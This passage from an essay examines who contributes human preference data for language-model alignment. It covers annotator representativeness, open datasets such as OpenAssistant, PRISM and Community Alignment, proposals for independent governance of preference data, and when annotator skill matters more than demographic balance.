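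The rule about padding removes only half of the error because people disagree about what counts as padding.

OpenAssistant's shortage of women probably mattered little when volunteers only had to spot a factual error, but more when they had to decide whether a warning was adequate. Anthropic's general workers had a much better gender balance, but none of those who answered the survey was under 25, and they had few rules to limit the effect of their own views when they judged harm. Where young adults see harm differently from older people, these workers' judgments could be further from the public's than those of OpenAssistant's volunteers.

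A dataset built with detailed rules still reflects values, because someone has to choose the rules. OpenAssistant's volunteers could rate each guideline in a survey and propose changes on GitHub, so they had some influence over the rules, but people who had never heard of the project had none. The ranking rules had no effect on which subjects came up. Kilcher and colleagues suggest that starting conversations from random Wikipedia pages might have reduced the influence of volunteers' own interests.

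### Does openness make alignment more democratic?

Kilcher and colleagues begin their case for open data with cost. Good human feedback is expensive and usually private, so only a few laboratories can study how to align models with it. Publishing a large dataset lets many more people do that research. This claim about access is reasonable, but the paper's subtitle, "Democratizing Large Language Model Alignment", suggests a more ambitious one, that the public gains a say in how models behave.

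The main objection to the idea that volunteers speak for the public is that open access doesn't lead to equal participation. Anyone could join OpenAssistant, but people first had to hear about it, have free time and write in a language the site supported. Most contributors were young men. Those who contributed more also had more influence on the data, and Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that this probably over-represents the values of the most active users.

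Equal participation wouldn't guarantee equal control. Ziems and colleagues point out that the people with power over annotators, such as project managers and clients, often choose which values the labels should express. Even if a group of annotators is perfectly representative, the labels it produces by following a company's instructions mostly reflect the company's values.

Defenders of open data can reply that outsiders can inspect, reweight and add to it, but can do none of this with a company's private data. This is a good argument, but it is stronger for some datasets than for others.

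Inspecting preference data requires only the published file, but reweighting it also requires contributor IDs and personal details, which PRISM and Community Alignment include and HH-RLHF lacks. PRISM and Community Alignment also have subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. PRISM's covers 473 people in the United States and Britain, and Community Alignment's covers 2,215 in five countries. Zhang and colleagues avoid calling the Community Alignment subset representative because they didn't also match it on education and region.

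Researchers could extend a dataset by showing its prompts and answers to people the original project missed, but those people could choose only among the existing answers. Zhang and colleagues had 21 models answer everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or writing help. Only 15% of sets of four answers from the same model included at least one that reflected traditional values, such as religious belief. The figure rose to 60% when the researchers asked for four answers representing diverse values. Recruiting more religious people to judge the usual answers would therefore reveal little about what they want, and it would require funding that an open licence doesn't provide.

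### The proposal for an independent body

Bai and colleagues wrote in 2022 that researchers alone should not decide how AI systems behave. As "just one speculative possibility", they suggested that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could collect a high-quality set of preference comparisons. Its governance would give more of society a say in how it chose and collected the data. Developers could use the dataset for training and testing, and it might help to set standards. Bai and colleagues contrasted this with the existing arrangement, in which private companies with financial interests made these decisions behind closed doors.

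By late 2026 no organisation seems to have done this in full, although several projects have tried parts of it. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how Anthropic trained a model on principles gathered from a roughly representative sample of 1,000 American adults. Anthropic presented the project as an alternative to the "outsized role" that developers usually play. But the participants supplied general principles, which an AI then applied, and Anthropic organised the exercise itself.

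In 2025, OpenAI collected views on its Model Spec from more than 1,000 people around the world. The Model Spec sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. It also published the data. Because OpenAI kept the final decision, the participants gave evidence in Coyne's sense but had no authority.

Some open datasets come from outside the AI companies. The French government's compar:IA and Oxford's PRISM are more independent than a company's own project, but compar:IA relies on whoever visits the site, and PRISM was a research project, not a permanent institution. Meta consulted an external advisory group about its plans for Community Alignment, which gave outsiders some influence, but Meta still ran the project. According to Future of Good's *How a new foundation wants to help non-profits lead the conversation*,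 the founder of the Human Feedback Foundation, a non-profit that is part of the Linux Foundation, hoped to fund open-source projects, which is different from collecting a standard dataset.

Anthropic has continued to write its models' values itself. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* discusses the 79-page "constitution" that the company published in January 2026 to describe its intentions for Claude. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had finished surveying 51,993 Americans, recruited through YouGov and weighted to be nationally representative. The survey covered attitudes to AI and did not produce preference comparisons, but it shows that a company can reach people who don't use its products. In June 2026, *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) called for a new public body, a "People's AI Constitution Council".

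### When skill and care matter more

Some researchers think projects should worry less about who contributors are and more about how well they judge. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many recorded choices don't express a real preference. Its experiments used the PRISM and PluriHarms datasets. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points. The inconsistent answers leaned in one direction, so collecting more of them would not have cancelled out the error.

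This is a strong argument for first checking whether annotators answer carefully, since careless answers don't represent the public's views even when the sample is representative. It doesn't show that the careful annotators resemble the public, so a project should also compare the people it removed with those it kept.

Skill matters most when an answer can contain errors that ordinary people won't notice. In one of Anthropic's tests, a reward model trained on its workers' choices scored a confident explanation of American presidential elections much higher than a reply that admitted ignorance. The explanation gave the number of electors as 270, which is the number needed to win; there are 538. Anthropic's researchers had written both replies, so the pair differed from the model's training data. Still, a representative sample of adults would be a poor safeguard against such mistakes, because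 many of them don't know the number of electors either, and many would also miss errors in medical doses or computer code.

Judging harm is different, because the people at risk may know things that specialists don't. Coyne argues that such tasks need a wide range of people, but not necessarily a proportional sample. A group that makes up 1% of the population would have five members in a proportional pool of 500, which is too few to learn much about its experience. A project concerned about harm to that group should recruit more members than a proportional sample would include.

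Coyne thinks the designers may decide matters of style themselves, since the product and its reputation belong to them. That argument is less convincing for an open dataset, which is not tied to a single product. Expertise can make answers to contested political questions more factually accurate, but it does not give anyone the right to decide for everyone else whether a chatbot should take sides.

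Real prompts often combine these tasks, so Coyne recommends splitting the judgement into parts, each with its own pool and instructions. Separate pools would cost more, and someone would still have to decide when a gain in accuracy justifies making an answer harder to read. Coyne treats that as another question to assign to the designers, to people with relevant knowledge or to the public.
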